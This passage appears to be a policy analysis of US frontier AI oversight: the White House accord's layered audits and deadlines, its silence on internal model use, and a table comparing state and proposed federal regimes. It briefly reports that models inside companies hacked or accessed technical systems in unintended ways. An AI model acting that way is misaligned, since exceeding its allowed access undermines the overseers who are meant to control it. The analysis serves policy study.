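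### Audits without a law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure that problems are fixed.

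The accord is one page long and has no legal force. It sets no qualifications for auditors, prescribes no methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then too. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards they are meant to check are ready, though a good auditor could use that time to point out what the standards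 lack.

The accord does not appear to mention internal use. It covers controls "during training and deployment". If deployment means release, as it does in California law, a company could argue that the accord does not cover the weeks between training and release. But the accord names the danger that models hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and the best-known examples of that in 2026 came from models inside the companies. An auditor who ignored internal use would miss the incidents that gave the clearest reason for an audit.

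Between a report and a licence there are therefore several intermediate steps:

| Arrangement | Standard | Who checks | Legal force | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | The developer's own framework | State officials, mostly from the developer's reports | Binding | Covered in the framework and confidential summaries |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer's own framework | A yearly outside auditor, as well as officials | Binding | Covered through the framework |
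| White House accord | The developer's own controls | An outside auditor and a board committee | None | Not named, but the listed dangers fit it |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's federal plan | Minimum federal standards | Independent assurance from the government | Proposal only | Confidential federal access to information on internal models and automated research |

The federal plan, which Americans for Responsible Innovation would limit to a handful of well-funded developers, is the only one in which someone other than the developer decides what counts as adequate. This is a larger change than adding an auditor, because officials who write the standard can also find that a company has failed it, which brings them much closer to deciding whether the company may go ahead.

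### Stable, or a stage

Several things suggest disclosure will last. Three states have adopted nearly the same law, and CSIS sees "signs of an emerging consensus" on safety frameworks, including in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June, before their FRONTIER Act, that would have made the states' approach national, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Large developers supported the Illinois law, including its audit requirement, and now have staff and procedures for this kind of rule.

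The presidential veto also protects the compromise from stricter federal law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation but thinks the veto gives light-touch rules a better chance. An approval rule would therefore need many Republican votes or a new president.

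Other evidence suggests that disclosure is an early stage of regulation. Illinois added audits less than a year after California dropped them. The accord says that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Carnegie report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should now build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need later, while avoiding overregulation.

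Politics has moved the same way since the summer. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November. They also describe a roadmap in which Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could keep adding duties.

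The elections also gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30. That may matter less for internal use than it seems, because Newsom and Hochul, the two governors who insisted on weaker bills, are both Democrats. They objected to restrictions and standards, and Illinois's governor has since signed an audit requirement that the largest developers supported. More states could copy that requirement fairly easily, but no state legislature has yet passed a bill requiring approval for internal use.
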